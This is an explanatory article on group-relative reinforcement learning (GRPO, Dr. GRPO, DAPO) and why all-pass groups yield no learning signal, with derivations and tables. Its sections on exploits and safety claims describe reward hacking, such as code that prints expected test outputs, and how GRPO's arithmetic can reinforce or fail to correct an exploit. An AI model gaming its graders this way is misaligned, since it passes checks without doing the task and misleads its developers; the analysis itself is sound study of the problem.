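# When every sampled response gets full reward: the vanishing learning signal in group-relative reinforcement learning

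## How group-relative training turns scores into learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule rates the result, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, apply it after the model has learned to predict text. In group-relative methods, one branch of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt earns credit only for doing better than the others. The best known of these methods is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in February 2024 to train a model on mathematics. Under GRPO, when every attempt at a task gets full marks, no attempt is better than the rest, so the model learns nothing from that task in that step.

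### The training loop

A training run uses a set of prompts, each of which is a task such as a maths problem or a coding exercise. In every step, the model writes responses to a batch of prompts, and each response is one complete attempt at the task. The model picks each token (a word or a piece of one) at random, using probabilities it computes as it writes, so two responses to the same prompt can differ, and one can be right while the other is wrong. A grader then scores each response, in the simplest case with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Finally, an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities, to make responses like the rewarded ones more likely.

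Researchers call this arrangement reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because a program can check the result without a human judge. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes it as the dominant recipe for teaching mathematical reasoning to pretrained language models. For maths, the program usually compares the final answer with a reference answer, and for code, it runs the submission in a sandbox. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) gives both as standard examples and names GRPO as the commonly adopted training method.

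*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports a large run of this kind. The training data included 26,000 maths problems, 17,000 competition programming problems with hidden test cases, and 8,000 bugs from real software projects, where a fix had to pass unit tests. The developers left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily check them. For R1-Zero, the version trained only with reinforcement learning, they sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions per step. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

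The accuracy grader in that run looked only at the outcome. A correct answer earned the same credit whether the reasoning behind it was sound, lucky or wrong. (R1-Zero also earned a separate reward for laying out its responses in the required format, so two correct responses could still end up with different totals.)

### Why the update subtracts a baseline

The usual way to turn scores into a change of parameters is the policy gradient, "policy" being the field's word for the model under training. For a whole response it has the form

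$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\hat A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ writes response $y$ to prompt $x$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make that response more likely. The multiplier $\hat A$ is the advantage. A positive advantage raises the response's probability, a negative one lowers it, and a larger magnitude strengthens the effect. The hat on $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the sampled responses.

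The simplest choice would be to use the raw reward as the advantage. Training would then push up the probability of every passing response with strength 1 and ignore every failing one. This works on average, but it is noisy. Suppose the model's pass rate on a prompt, the probability that a freshly sampled response gets full reward, is 0.9. About nine in ten sampled responses then get the full push. Since the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1, each of these gains at the expense of the others, including equally good responses that weren't sampled, so much of the change depends on which responses happened to be drawn.

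Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect on this prompt, removes most of that variance. With a baseline of 0.9, a pass gets a multiplier of 0.1 and a fail gets −0.9, so the average squared multiplier drops from 0.9 to 0.09. The direction of the expected update stays the same because the gradient term averages to zero over the model's own responses (their total probability cannot change), so subtracting a constant multiple of it changes nothing on average. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, treat it as uncontroversial that any baseline that does not depend on the response preserves the gradient and cuts its variance. Developers have disagreed about where the baseline should come from.

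*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) described PPO, the method that most language-model developers used first, and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO typically trains a value function alongside the policy to predict how much reward will follow from the current position. It also clips the update to keep one lucky batch from damaging the model. Once a single round of training has changed an action's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%, in the direction the advantage favours, changing it further does not improve the training objective.

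For language models, the value function is usually a second network about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. Estimating value is also difficult because the grader scores a response only at the end, so the network has to predict from a partial solution whether the final answer will be right. DeepSeek-AI points out that long reasoning makes this harder, because a model may revise or abandon its early steps later in the same response.

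### GRPO's answer: the group's own mean

Shao, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped the value network. They sampled a group of responses to each question, 64 in their experiments, and used the group's average reward as the baseline. If a group holds $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

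where std is the standard deviation, the typical distance of a reward from the group's mean. Every token in the response receives the same $A_i$. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and adds a KL penalty, a term that grows as the model's probabilities drift away from those of a fixed reference copy.

The group mean depends partly on the response being evaluated, since that response is one of the $G$ in the group, but this dependence is harmless. Bay and Yearick show that subtracting the group mean gives exactly $(G-1)/G$ times the result of subtracting the mean of the *other* responses, which is a legitimate baseline. In a group of eight the factor is 7/8, and a slightly larger step size makes up for it. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, changes how much weight prompts of different difficulty receive.

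When DeepSeek's researchers compared GRPO with PPO on a set of maths problems, PPO did considerably worse at a common default setting but came close to GRPO with careful tuning. The case for GRPO in *DeepSeek-R1* therefore rests mostly on avoiding PPO's second network and the tuning, and much less on getting a better final model.

A group of eight shows the arithmetic. Say six responses pass and two fail, so the rewards are six 1s and two 0s.

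- The mean is 6/8 = 0.75.
- A pass lies 0.25 above the mean and a fail 0.75 below it. The average squared distance is (6 × 0.0625 + 2 × 0.5625)/8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.433.
- Each pass gets an advantage of 0.25/0.433 ≈ +0.58.
- Each fail gets −0.75/0.433 ≈ −1.73.

The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so the rarer outcome carries more weight per response. With six passes and two fails, each fail counts three times as much as each pass. With two passes and six fails, the magnitudes swap, and each pass gets +1.73. The scale of the rewards has no effect. A grader that returned 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 would produce the same advantages, because the formula only measures how each response compares with the rest of its group.

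*DeepSeekMath* scored responses with a reward model, a neural network that rates them on a continuous scale. The 64 ratings in a group would seldom all be identical, so the original experiments offered few chances to see what happens when they are. Such ties became common once developers combined GRPO with graders that return only two values.

### Mixed groups, saturated prompts and DAPO

When a grader marks each response right or wrong, a group can be all-pass, all-fail or mixed. Every response in an all-pass group gets full reward, none in an all-fail group does, and a mixed group has at least one right response and one wrong one. Only mixed groups produce a learning signal, because identical rewards give every response an advantage of zero.

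These words describe one draw of $G$ responses, while the pass rate depends on the prompt and the current model, so it changes during training. A prompt is saturated when its pass rate is so close to 1 that most of its groups are all-pass. At a pass rate of 0.99, about 92% of groups of eight are all-pass. A saturated prompt may have produced mixed groups a few hundred steps earlier, before the model improved, and it can stop being saturated if the model gets worse.

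*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method built around this fact. The team, from ByteDance's Seed group, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, published it in March 2025 with its code and a dataset of 17,000 maths prompts whose answers are all whole numbers, which makes them easy to check. DAPO, short for Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization, modifies GRPO in several ways. For example, it removes the KL penalty, because the team argues that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway.

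The relevant modification is dynamic sampling. After grading, the trainer discards every all-pass and all-fail group, then samples more prompts until mixed groups fill the batch.

Under plain GRPO, a saturated prompt takes up a place in the batch even though its reward contributes nothing to the update. DAPO gives that place to a prompt on which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. *DAPO* presents this as a way to improve efficiency and stability, but the replacement also changes which prompts influence the model.

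### Exploits

A grader is a stand-in for what the developer wants, but it can reward responses the developer doesn't want. An exploit is a response that gets full reward from a flawed grader without doing the task as intended, such as a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. Producing exploits is called reward hacking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and closes its eyes.

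DeepSeek's developers chose rule-based graders for R1's reasoning tasks partly because they had seen models learn to hack neural reward models during large-scale training. Fixed rules are harder to fool, but they still have gaps. A test suite may miss an important case, and an answer checker may accept a wrong answer. Graders can also reject correct answers, which can make a prompt look unsolved when the model has solved it. *Where the Verifier Fails* examines this kind of error in mathematics.

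### Two claims about safety

Two claims about safety depend on this mechanism. The first is that a capped reward stops affecting training once the model reaches the cap, so training does not drive the model towards increasingly extreme answers on prompts it has mastered.

The worry behind this claim predates GRPO. *Edge instantiation*, an article on the Alignment Forum, describes an agent with orders to fill a cauldron. If its score rises with the amount of water, 4,000 buckets score higher than four, and the agent floods the building. Scoring 1 for at least four buckets and 0 otherwise removes the gain from extra water. The article objects that such an agent may still go to extremes, for example by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron, to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. This objection assumes that the agent calculates probabilities and maximises them. A GRPO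 update responds only to failures that appear in a sample, and these are rare at a pass rate of 99.9%, so the push towards 99.99% also becomes rare, though it never quite disappears.

Amodei and colleagues proposed capping rewards in 2016, but noted a limit to this approach. A cap can rule out strategies that pursue a huge reward at very low odds, but it can't stop a cleaning robot from getting full reward by closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt. The same problem arises with a saturated prompt. If the model passes it by using an exploit every time, every response in the group gets full reward, so there is no learning signal to correct the exploit.

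The second claim is that the pressure moves to harder prompts, where exploiting the grader may be the easiest way to pass. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) suggests a simple reason for this shift in its explanation of a failed run. The model learned nothing from GRPO on 30 prompts but did learn once the set grew to 1,000. The smaller run repeated each prompt about 80 times, and the paper proposes that most prompts stopped contributing while a handful came to dominate the update. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the paper does not report how many groups had zero advantage.

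The part about exploits is more contentious. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), on a language model trained partly in this way, comes close to stating it, saying that near saturation, small grader errors and incomplete code tests can dominate the remaining signal. The model's developers traced some stalled runs to flaws that made a shortcut easier than genuine reasoning. One such shortcut can count heavily under the GRPO formula. If seven legitimate attempts at a hard prompt fail and an eighth response passes by using an exploit, the exploit gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each legitimate attempt gets about −0.38.

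Researchers disagree about whether reward hacking grows over a training run. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts. In the first, training with automatic graders is robust to wrongly accepted answers, and any hacking was already present in the model before training. In the second, training amplifies traces of hacking until they spread. Shifting training pressure towards hard prompts should do little to increase hacking under the first account, but under the second, much depends on how accurate the graders are on prompts the model has not yet mastered.

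## Theory: why an all-pass group teaches nothing

Both safety claims rest on the same calculation of how GRPO updates the model from a group of rewards that are each 1 or 0. The update is zero for an all-pass group. The calculation also gives the size of the update for every mixed group, which we can use to work out how training behaves on a prompt just before it saturates.

### From rewards to advantages

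Suppose $k$ of the $G$ responses pass. The mean reward is $k/G$, so each pass lies $(G-k)/G$ above the mean and each fail lies $k/G$ below it. The average squared distance from the mean is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{G}\left[k\left(\frac{G-k}{G}\right)^2 + (G-k)\left(\frac{k}{G}\right)^2\right] = \frac{k(G-k)}{G^2},$$

and the standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Dividing each distance by $\sigma$ leaves two possible advantages:

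$$A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

With six passes in a group of eight, these give the +0.58 and −1.73 of the earlier example.

In an all-pass group, $k = G$. Every reward equals the mean, so the numerator of the advantage and the standard deviation in its denominator are both zero. Because 0/0 is undefined, implementations add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the denominator. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the resulting advantage as $(1-1)/(0+\epsilon) = 0$ for every response. According to the paper, developers can easily miss this because the loss and accuracy curves look stable while the updates lose their effect.

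### From advantages to the update

To get the whole update, write $s_i$ for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, the direction that makes response $i$ more likely. Let $\bar s_+$ be the average of these directions over the passes and $\bar s_-$ the average over the fails. In a mixed group, the $k$ passes share one advantage and the $G-k$ fails share the other, so

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i s_i = \frac{1}{G}\left[k\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}\,\bar s_+ - (G-k)\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}\,\bar s_-\right] = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-).$$

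Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity, because the multiplier in front is $\sigma$ itself. The bracket $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ is the direction of the update: towards what the passes have in common and away from what the fails have in common. The multiplier determines how far the model moves in that direction. For a group of 16, the values are:

| Passes out of 16 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail | Multiplier $\sigma$ |
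|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | 0.242 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.500 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | 0.242 |
| 16 | 0 | no fails | 0 |

A group split evenly between passes and fails moves the model furthest. A group with one fail moves it about half as far for the same difference in direction, and a group with no fails doesn't move it at all.

The advantages in an all-pass group are exactly zero because the baseline is the group's own mean. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) uses a fixed reference instead, giving every pass an advantage of +1 and every fail −1 regardless of the other responses. An all-pass group then produces an update.

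On a saturated prompt, though, that update carries little information. The directions $s_i$ average to zero over everything the model might write, the same fact that makes a baseline harmless. If $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the expected directions of a pass and a fail, and $p$ is the pass rate, then

$$p\,m_+ + (1-p)\,m_- = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m_+ = -\frac{1-p}{p}\,m_-.$$

At $p = 0.95$, the expected direction of a pass is one nineteenth as long as that of a fail, and at $p = 1$ it vanishes. Raising the probability of sixteen passes equally therefore moves the model mostly towards the particular correct responses it sampled. Almost all the learning signal on such a prompt comes from fails, which an all-pass group does not contain.

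Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, restore the signal another way, by adding imaginary zero rewards before computing the mean and standard deviation. Adding two zeros to eight passes gives a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so each real pass gets an advantage of +0.5. They describe this as strengthening the signal without adding new information, which fits the algebra above.

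### Where the identity holds

Bay and Yearick's identity is exact for right-or-wrong rewards on the first update after sampling, before the model has changed, if clipping and the KL penalty are left out. Real runs go beyond these conditions. The *DAPO* run made 16 updates after each round of sampling, so the model had already changed for most of them. GRPO corrects for this by multiplying each token's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one and clipping the result. Both steps alter the size and direction of the update from a mixed group.

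The way the objective averages over tokens also affects how much each response contributes to $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$. The original GRPO objective averages within each response, so each token in a long response gets less weight. DAPO averages over all tokens in the group, so longer responses count for more.

Every response in an all-pass group has an advantage of zero, so the probability ratio times the advantage is also zero, whether or not the trainer clips the ratio and however it weights the tokens. Such a group can contribute to the gradient only if the trainer changes the rewards or the baseline, or adds another term to the objective.

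### How often a group is unanimous

If each response passes with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $G$ pass with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance of a unanimous group is the sum,

$$P(\text{unanimous}) = p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

On an easy prompt, the second term is negligible. With $G = 16$ and $p = 0.95$, the first term is $0.95^{16} \approx 0.44$, so about 44% of groups are all-pass and the model learns nothing from them. At $p = 0.99$, the share rises to about 85%.

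Larger groups reduce the all-pass share whenever $p$ is below 1, because each extra response is another chance to sample a failure. At $p = 0.95$, doubling the group size to 32 cuts the share to 19%, and a group of 64 cuts it to about 4%. At $p = 1$, every group is all-pass regardless of its size, because $1^G = 1$ for every $G$.

The improvement takes many more responses, however. At $p = 0.95$, the expected multiplier over all possible groups, including all-pass ones, is about 0.155 for 16 responses and about 0.21 for 64, so sampling four times as many responses makes the expected update roughly a third larger. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt needs 11 responses at a pass rate of 0.5, and 69 at 0.95, for its expected update to reach 95% of the size that an unlimited group would give.

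The formula assumes that responses are independent. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) states this assumption explicitly when it derives the same probability. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, consider it optimistic because responses to one question tend to fail in similar ways. This seems a minor concern for a single prompt and a frozen model, because the trainer draws each response separately and $p$ already reflects how alike the responses are.

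Putting an average pass rate into the formula causes a bigger error. Suppose half the prompts have a pass rate of 1 and the other half 0.9. The average is 0.95, so the formula predicts that 44% of groups of 16 will be all-pass, but the correct figure is 59%. Any estimate for a whole dataset therefore needs the spread of pass rates as well as the mean.

### The last stage before saturation

As the pass rate approaches 1, the mixed groups that remain look more and more alike:

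| Pass rate | All 16 pass | Exactly one fails | Two or more fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.8% | 11.3% | 85.9% |
| 0.90 | 18.5% | 32.9% | 48.5% |
| 0.95 | 44.0% | 37.1% | 18.9% |
| 0.99 | 85.1% | 13.8% | 1.1% |
| 0.999 | 98.4% | 1.6% | 0.01% |

At a pass rate of 0.99, about six groups in seven produce no learning signal, and more than nine in ten of the rest contain exactly one failure. That failure gets an advantage of about −3.87, while each of the 15 passes gets +0.26.

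Zhou and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with GRPO and compared its responses before training with those after 240 steps. As accuracy rose, most responses had advantages at or just above zero, while wrong responses became rarer and had large negative advantages. The researchers call this advantage contraction. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, conclude that saturated problems lack accessible failures, which still exist but seldom turn up in ordinary sampling.

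The correction for a lone failure grows with the group size $G$. Its advantage is $-\sqrt{G-1}$, which is −2.65 in a group of eight and −7.94 in a group of 64. (Some implementations divide by $G-1$ instead of $G$ in the variance, which makes every advantage slightly smaller, −3.75 instead of −3.87 for a lone failure among 16.) In a group of 16, the 15 small positive advantages equal the one negative advantage in total size, so the update as a whole is not unusually large, but it depends heavily on the one failure because $\bar s_-$ is an average over a single response.

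That makes the grader's mistakes harmful. If the model always solves a prompt but the grader wrongly rejects one correct response in a hundred, the prompt's measured pass rate in GRPO is 0.99, and every nonzero update from it pushes the model away from a correct response.

The same arithmetic favors an established exploit. If 15 responses pass by exploiting the grader and the sixteenth is an honest attempt that fails, the honest attempt gets an advantage of −3.87. By the time every response passes and the pressure to exploit the grader further disappears, training has already made most of the alternatives less likely.

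### Other baselines fade too

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), a variant that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation or the response length. If $k$ of the $G$ responses pass, each pass gets $1 - k/G$ and each fail gets $-k/G$. With 15 passes and one fail, these values are +0.06 and −0.94, compared with +0.26 and −3.87 in GRPO.

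If we repeat the earlier derivation without dividing by the standard deviation, the update is $\sigma^2(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$, so the multiplier is the variance. It is also zero for an all-pass group, and it falls proportionally faster than GRPO's multiplier as the pass rate approaches 1. In very large groups, GRPO's multiplier approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and Dr. GRPO's approaches $p(1-p)$. The table shows each as a share of its value at a pass rate of 0.5.

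| Pass rate | GRPO, relative strength | Dr. GRPO, relative strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.90 | 60% | 36% |
| 0.95 | 44% | 19% |
| 0.99 | 20% | 4% |
| 1.00 | 0% | 0% |

These figures help explain why two papers seem to disagree about GRPO. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* criticises GRPO for giving more weight to very easy and very hard prompts, while Kim and colleagues derive the factor $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and conclude that GRPO gives such prompts almost no weight. Both are right, but they make different comparisons. GRPO gives an easy prompt less weight than a prompt of medium difficulty, but more weight than it would get if training simply maximised the average pass rate, as Dr. GRPO does.

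Bay and Yearick calculate that GRPO weights each unit of improvement in the pass rate $p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at $p = 0.5$ and about 4.6 at $p = 0.95$. With large groups, GRPO in effect maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which is steepest near $p = 0$ and $p = 1$, while Dr. GRPO maximises $p$ itself.

Dr. GRPO still weights prompts by $p(1-p)$, which favours those of medium difficulty. *DisCO* (2025) criticises this as a difficulty bias, but it is a bias only if the aim is to spend equal effort on every prompt. The factor comes from the pass rate $p$ itself, which responds less to a change in the model as it nears 0 or 1. Many implementations still divide by the standard deviation by default, according to *Honesty Is a Race* (2026).

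With a learned baseline, as in PPO, the learning signal also shrinks, but not to exactly zero. *Start Classifying* (2026), a paper on training better value networks, describes a simple case where a pass gets $1 - V$ and a fail gets $-V$, where $V$ is the network's prediction of success. If the network predicts 0.95, every response in an all-pass group gets +0.05. As the prediction approaches 1, the signal from each pass approaches zero, while a rare failure gets almost −1. If the network wrongly predicts 0.8 for the same prompt, each pass gets +0.2, four times as much.

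This option is still used. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) report in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* that a recipe with a learned value network and only one response per prompt matches or exceeds a group-based method on maths tasks. The unanimity formula does not apply here because a single response has no group.

The fading itself goes deeper than the choice of baseline. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved, before GRPO existed, that the expected gradient for a prompt must be small when its rewards vary little:

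$$\lVert \nabla_\theta V(x;\theta) \rVert \le 6\,L\,\gamma \cdot \operatorname{std}(r)^{2/3}.$$

Here $V(x;\theta)$ is the expected reward on prompt $x$, $L$ is the length of the response, and $\gamma$ measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. As the standard deviation of the reward goes to zero, so does the bound. The bound does not depend on the average reward, so the result covers prompts the model always fails as well as prompts it always solves. Razin and colleagues were mainly concerned with the failures. They extended the theorem to PPO and pointed out that Adam, the standard optimizer, does not solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch and leaves such a prompt's contribution as small as before relative to the others.

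GRPO's division by the standard deviation offsets part of this fading, but it can only do so in groups that contain a failure.

### The KL penalty

An all-pass group can still produce a gradient through a KL penalty, if the developers use one, or through any secondary reward that differs between correct responses.

The KL penalty does not depend on rewards. For each token it adds a push of $-\beta(1-u)$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $u$ is the token's probability under the reference copy divided by its current probability. Suppose training has raised a token's probability from 0.6 to 0.9. Then $u = 0.67$ and the push is $-0.33\beta$, back towards the old value. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *EP-GRPO* that when all rewards in a group are equal, this term alone guides the update. The model can therefore drift slightly backwards on a saturated prompt, and if it starts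 to fail again, the learning signal returns.

Many recent recipes omit this penalty. DAPO removes it, as the previous section explained, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* drops it for a different reason. The penalty keeps the model where a learned reward model is accurate, which is unnecessary if a rule-based grader is accurate everywhere. That argument is weaker for graders that misjudge some responses, because a model may produce those responses only after drifting far from its starting point. In runs without the penalty, an all-pass group with identical rewards contributes exactly zero gradient.

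### Secondary rewards

Developers often add small reward terms, such as a bonus for correct formatting or a deduction for excessive length. Sixteen correct responses can then have different totals, and GRPO compares those totals. Since all sixteen earn the same reward for correctness, the added terms alone determine their advantages. *EFRame* (2025) warns that this can penalise correct responses just for being longer, so its developers used plain right-or-wrong rewards wherever possible.

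Even a small deduction can have a large effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the deduction. Suppose all 16 responses are correct, and eight of them lose a small amount $\lambda$ for being long. The mean is $1 - \lambda/2$ and the standard deviation is $\lambda/2$, so the short responses get +1 and the long ones get −1, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

| Group of 16 | GRPO advantages | Dr. GRPO advantages |
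|---|---|---|
| 8 right, 8 wrong | ±1.00 | ±0.50 |
| All right, half lose 0.1 for length | ±1.00 | ±0.05 |
| All right, half lose 0.01 | ±1.00 | ±0.005 |
| All right, half lose 0.001 | ±1.00 | ±0.0005 |
| All right, no deductions | 0 | 0 |

A reward difference of 0.001 between two correct responses thus counts as much as the difference between right and wrong. If only one of the 16 responses loses 0.001, it gets an advantage of −3.87, the same as a wrong answer would get among 15 right ones. *LEAD* (2026) derives that the length penalty's weight cancels out in all-correct groups and concludes that the penalty acts at full strength whatever weight its developers chose.

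Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, states that the cancellation occurs when the spread of the secondary reward is much larger than both $\epsilon$ and any other differences in the group. The default $\epsilon$ in Wang's training software is one millionth, so even tiny rewards meet the first requirement. Wang tested the prediction on a language model that learned household tasks in a text-based simulation and earned a small reward for predicting what it would observe next. Training collapsed at weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, with success rates of 0% or 1%. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored performance to the level of a run without the extra reward.

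A second experiment, in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (Yu, 2026), supports the same conclusion. Yu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths problems and deducted up to 0.3 from the reward for length. Under plain GRPO, accuracy fell from about 72% to an average of 8% over four runs of 40 steps, and responses shrank to a few tokens. A single run with Dr. GRPO ended at 72%. Yu attributes the gap to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. In a group whose total rewards range from −0.30 to −0.05, this division produces advantages of about ±1.4, compared with ±0.12 without it.

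Both experiments concern all-*fail* groups, where the easiest way to gain reward was to fail in a shorter or more predictable way. The same algebra applies to all-pass groups, since it only requires the main reward to be tied, but the damage may differ. In an all-pass group, a length penalty favours shorter responses, which still solve the problem.

A group whose rewards are nearly equal can still harm training. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes this problem in image generation, where a reward model gives nearly identical scores to similar images. Dividing by the tiny spread turns noise in the scores into large advantages, and the image model learns to exploit that noise.

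Dropping the division shrinks these pushes but does not change their sign. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, works through a reward of 1 for a correct response no longer than the median correct one, 0.5 for a longer correct response and 0 for a wrong one. With 10 correct responses out of 16, the average reward is about 0.47, so a long correct response still scores above average. With 11 or more, the average is at least about 0.52, and every long correct response gets a negative advantage. The developers scaled advantages by a batch-wide figure instead of the group's own standard deviation, but subtracting the mean is enough to cause the problem. To prevent it, they raised any negative advantage of a correct response to zero.

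*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) finds the same difficulty in a group with 15 correct responses out of 16. The advantages must add up to zero, and with only one wrong response, some of the correct ones also get negative advantages. Secondary rewards therefore start to penalize correct responses before a prompt saturates.

### What DAPO's filter removes

DAPO includes a secondary reward, a penalty that grows as a response approaches the maximum length. Its filter counts only correct responses, so it removes an all-correct group even when the length penalty gives the responses different total rewards.

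Yu points out that verl, an open-source training library that implements DAPO, lets users choose which quantity the filter checks. The published recipe checks accuracy. If a user selects the total score instead, an all-correct or all-fail group with unequal length penalties passes the filter.

Yu ran DAPO once with each filter, keeping the same length deduction as before and changing nothing else. With the accuracy filter, the trainer sampled extra prompts in 29 of 40 steps, and the model's accuracy rose from 71% to 76%. With the score filter, it never needed extra prompts, because nearly every group had some difference in total reward, and accuracy fell from 72% to 16%. The fall came from all-fail groups that the score filter should have caught. Under the published rule, length penalties affect training only through groups that contain both correct and incorrect responses.

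## Theory: where the pressure goes after filtering

DAPO filters out groups whose responses all receive the same reward, because they provide no learning signal, and samples other groups to replace them. A prompt is more likely to supply a replacement if prompts of its difficulty often produce groups with mixed rewards.

### One step of dynamic sampling

*DAPO* sets out the procedure as a loop:

1. The trainer draws a batch of prompts from the dataset, and the current model writes $G$ responses to each.
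2. The grader scores every response.
3. The trainer drops every group whose responses are all right or all wrong and puts the rest in a buffer.
4. If the buffer holds too few groups, the trainer returns to the first step and draws more prompts.
5. Once the buffer is full, the trainer computes the advantages and updates the model.

The DAPO team used 512 prompts with 16 responses each, so a full batch holds 8,192 responses, not counting those discarded. The team accepted the extra sampling to reduce noise. Without refilling, fewer prompts contribute as the model improves, so their average varies more from batch to batch. The team adds that the extra sampling need not increase the time proportionally, because when the whole system waits for a batch to finish, a few very long responses take up most of the time.

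A dropped prompt stays in the dataset and can come up again once the model has changed. *ReNCE* (2026), which uses the same kind of filter in a related training method, calls the result an implicit curriculum. The filter leaves out problems that are too hard early in training, and later those that have become too easy.

### Which prompts fill the batch

A prompt gets through the filter with probability

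$$P(\text{survives}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

Swapping $p$ and $1-p$ leaves this formula unchanged, so a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time passes the filter exactly as often as one it solves 99% of the time. Prompts of middling difficulty pass much more often than either.

Suppose a pool contains 60% easy prompts with a pass rate of 0.99, 30% middling prompts at 0.5 and 10% hard prompts at 0.05. Later the model masters the middling prompts, which join the easy ones at 0.99, while the hard prompts stay where they were. With groups of 16, the batch changes as follows:

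| Pass rate | Chance of surviving | Early: pool | Early: batch | Later: pool | Later: batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 15% | 60% | 20% | 90% | 70% |
| 0.50 | almost 100% | 30% | 67% | none | none |
| 0.05 | 56% | 10% | 13% | 10% | 30% |

Filtering first shifts the pressure to prompts of middle difficulty. Hard prompts make up 10% of the pool and just 13% of the batch at first, and they reach 30% only once the middle tier has become easy. Even then, easy prompts fill most of the batch because they outnumber hard ones nine to one. The easy groups that survive filtering usually contain a single failure, so training on them mainly teaches the model to avoid that response.

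Prompts with a pass rate of zero get no pressure at any stage because the filter removes them every time, along with the prompts the model always solves.

Filling the batch also requires sampling more responses. The trainer needs about 2.2 prompts for every group it keeps from the early pool and 5.3 for every group from the later one. For a batch of DAPO's size, that is roughly 18,000 responses early and 43,000 later.

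The number of groups in each tier is a slightly inaccurate measure of the pressure, because a group split evenly between passes and failures moves the model further than a group with only one pass or one failure. If we weight each group by its multiplier $\sigma$, the middle tier accounts for about 79% of the early update and the hard tier for just over 8%. The hard tier's share rises to about 32% in the later pool.

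These proportions would be the same without the filter, because the mixed groups in a plain GRPO batch come from the three tiers in the same ratio. Saturation alone shifts the balance between tiers, while the filter increases the number of mixed groups in each batch. In an unfiltered batch of 512 prompts, the hard tier supplies about 29 mixed groups both early and late. With refilling, that number rises from about 64 early to about 151 late as the rest of the pool saturates.

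Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 prompts, with starting pass rates taken from a real collection of maths problems, and found that hard prompts benefited. After 150 steps with groups of eight, GRPO had raised the average pass rate on the hardest quarter to 0.99, compared with 0.88 for Dr. GRPO. DAPO raised it fastest but sampled 3.5 times as much. Each prompt had its own single parameter, and any pass moved that parameter in the right direction. The simulation therefore leaves out how learning on one prompt affects another and the possibility that a pass is an exploit.

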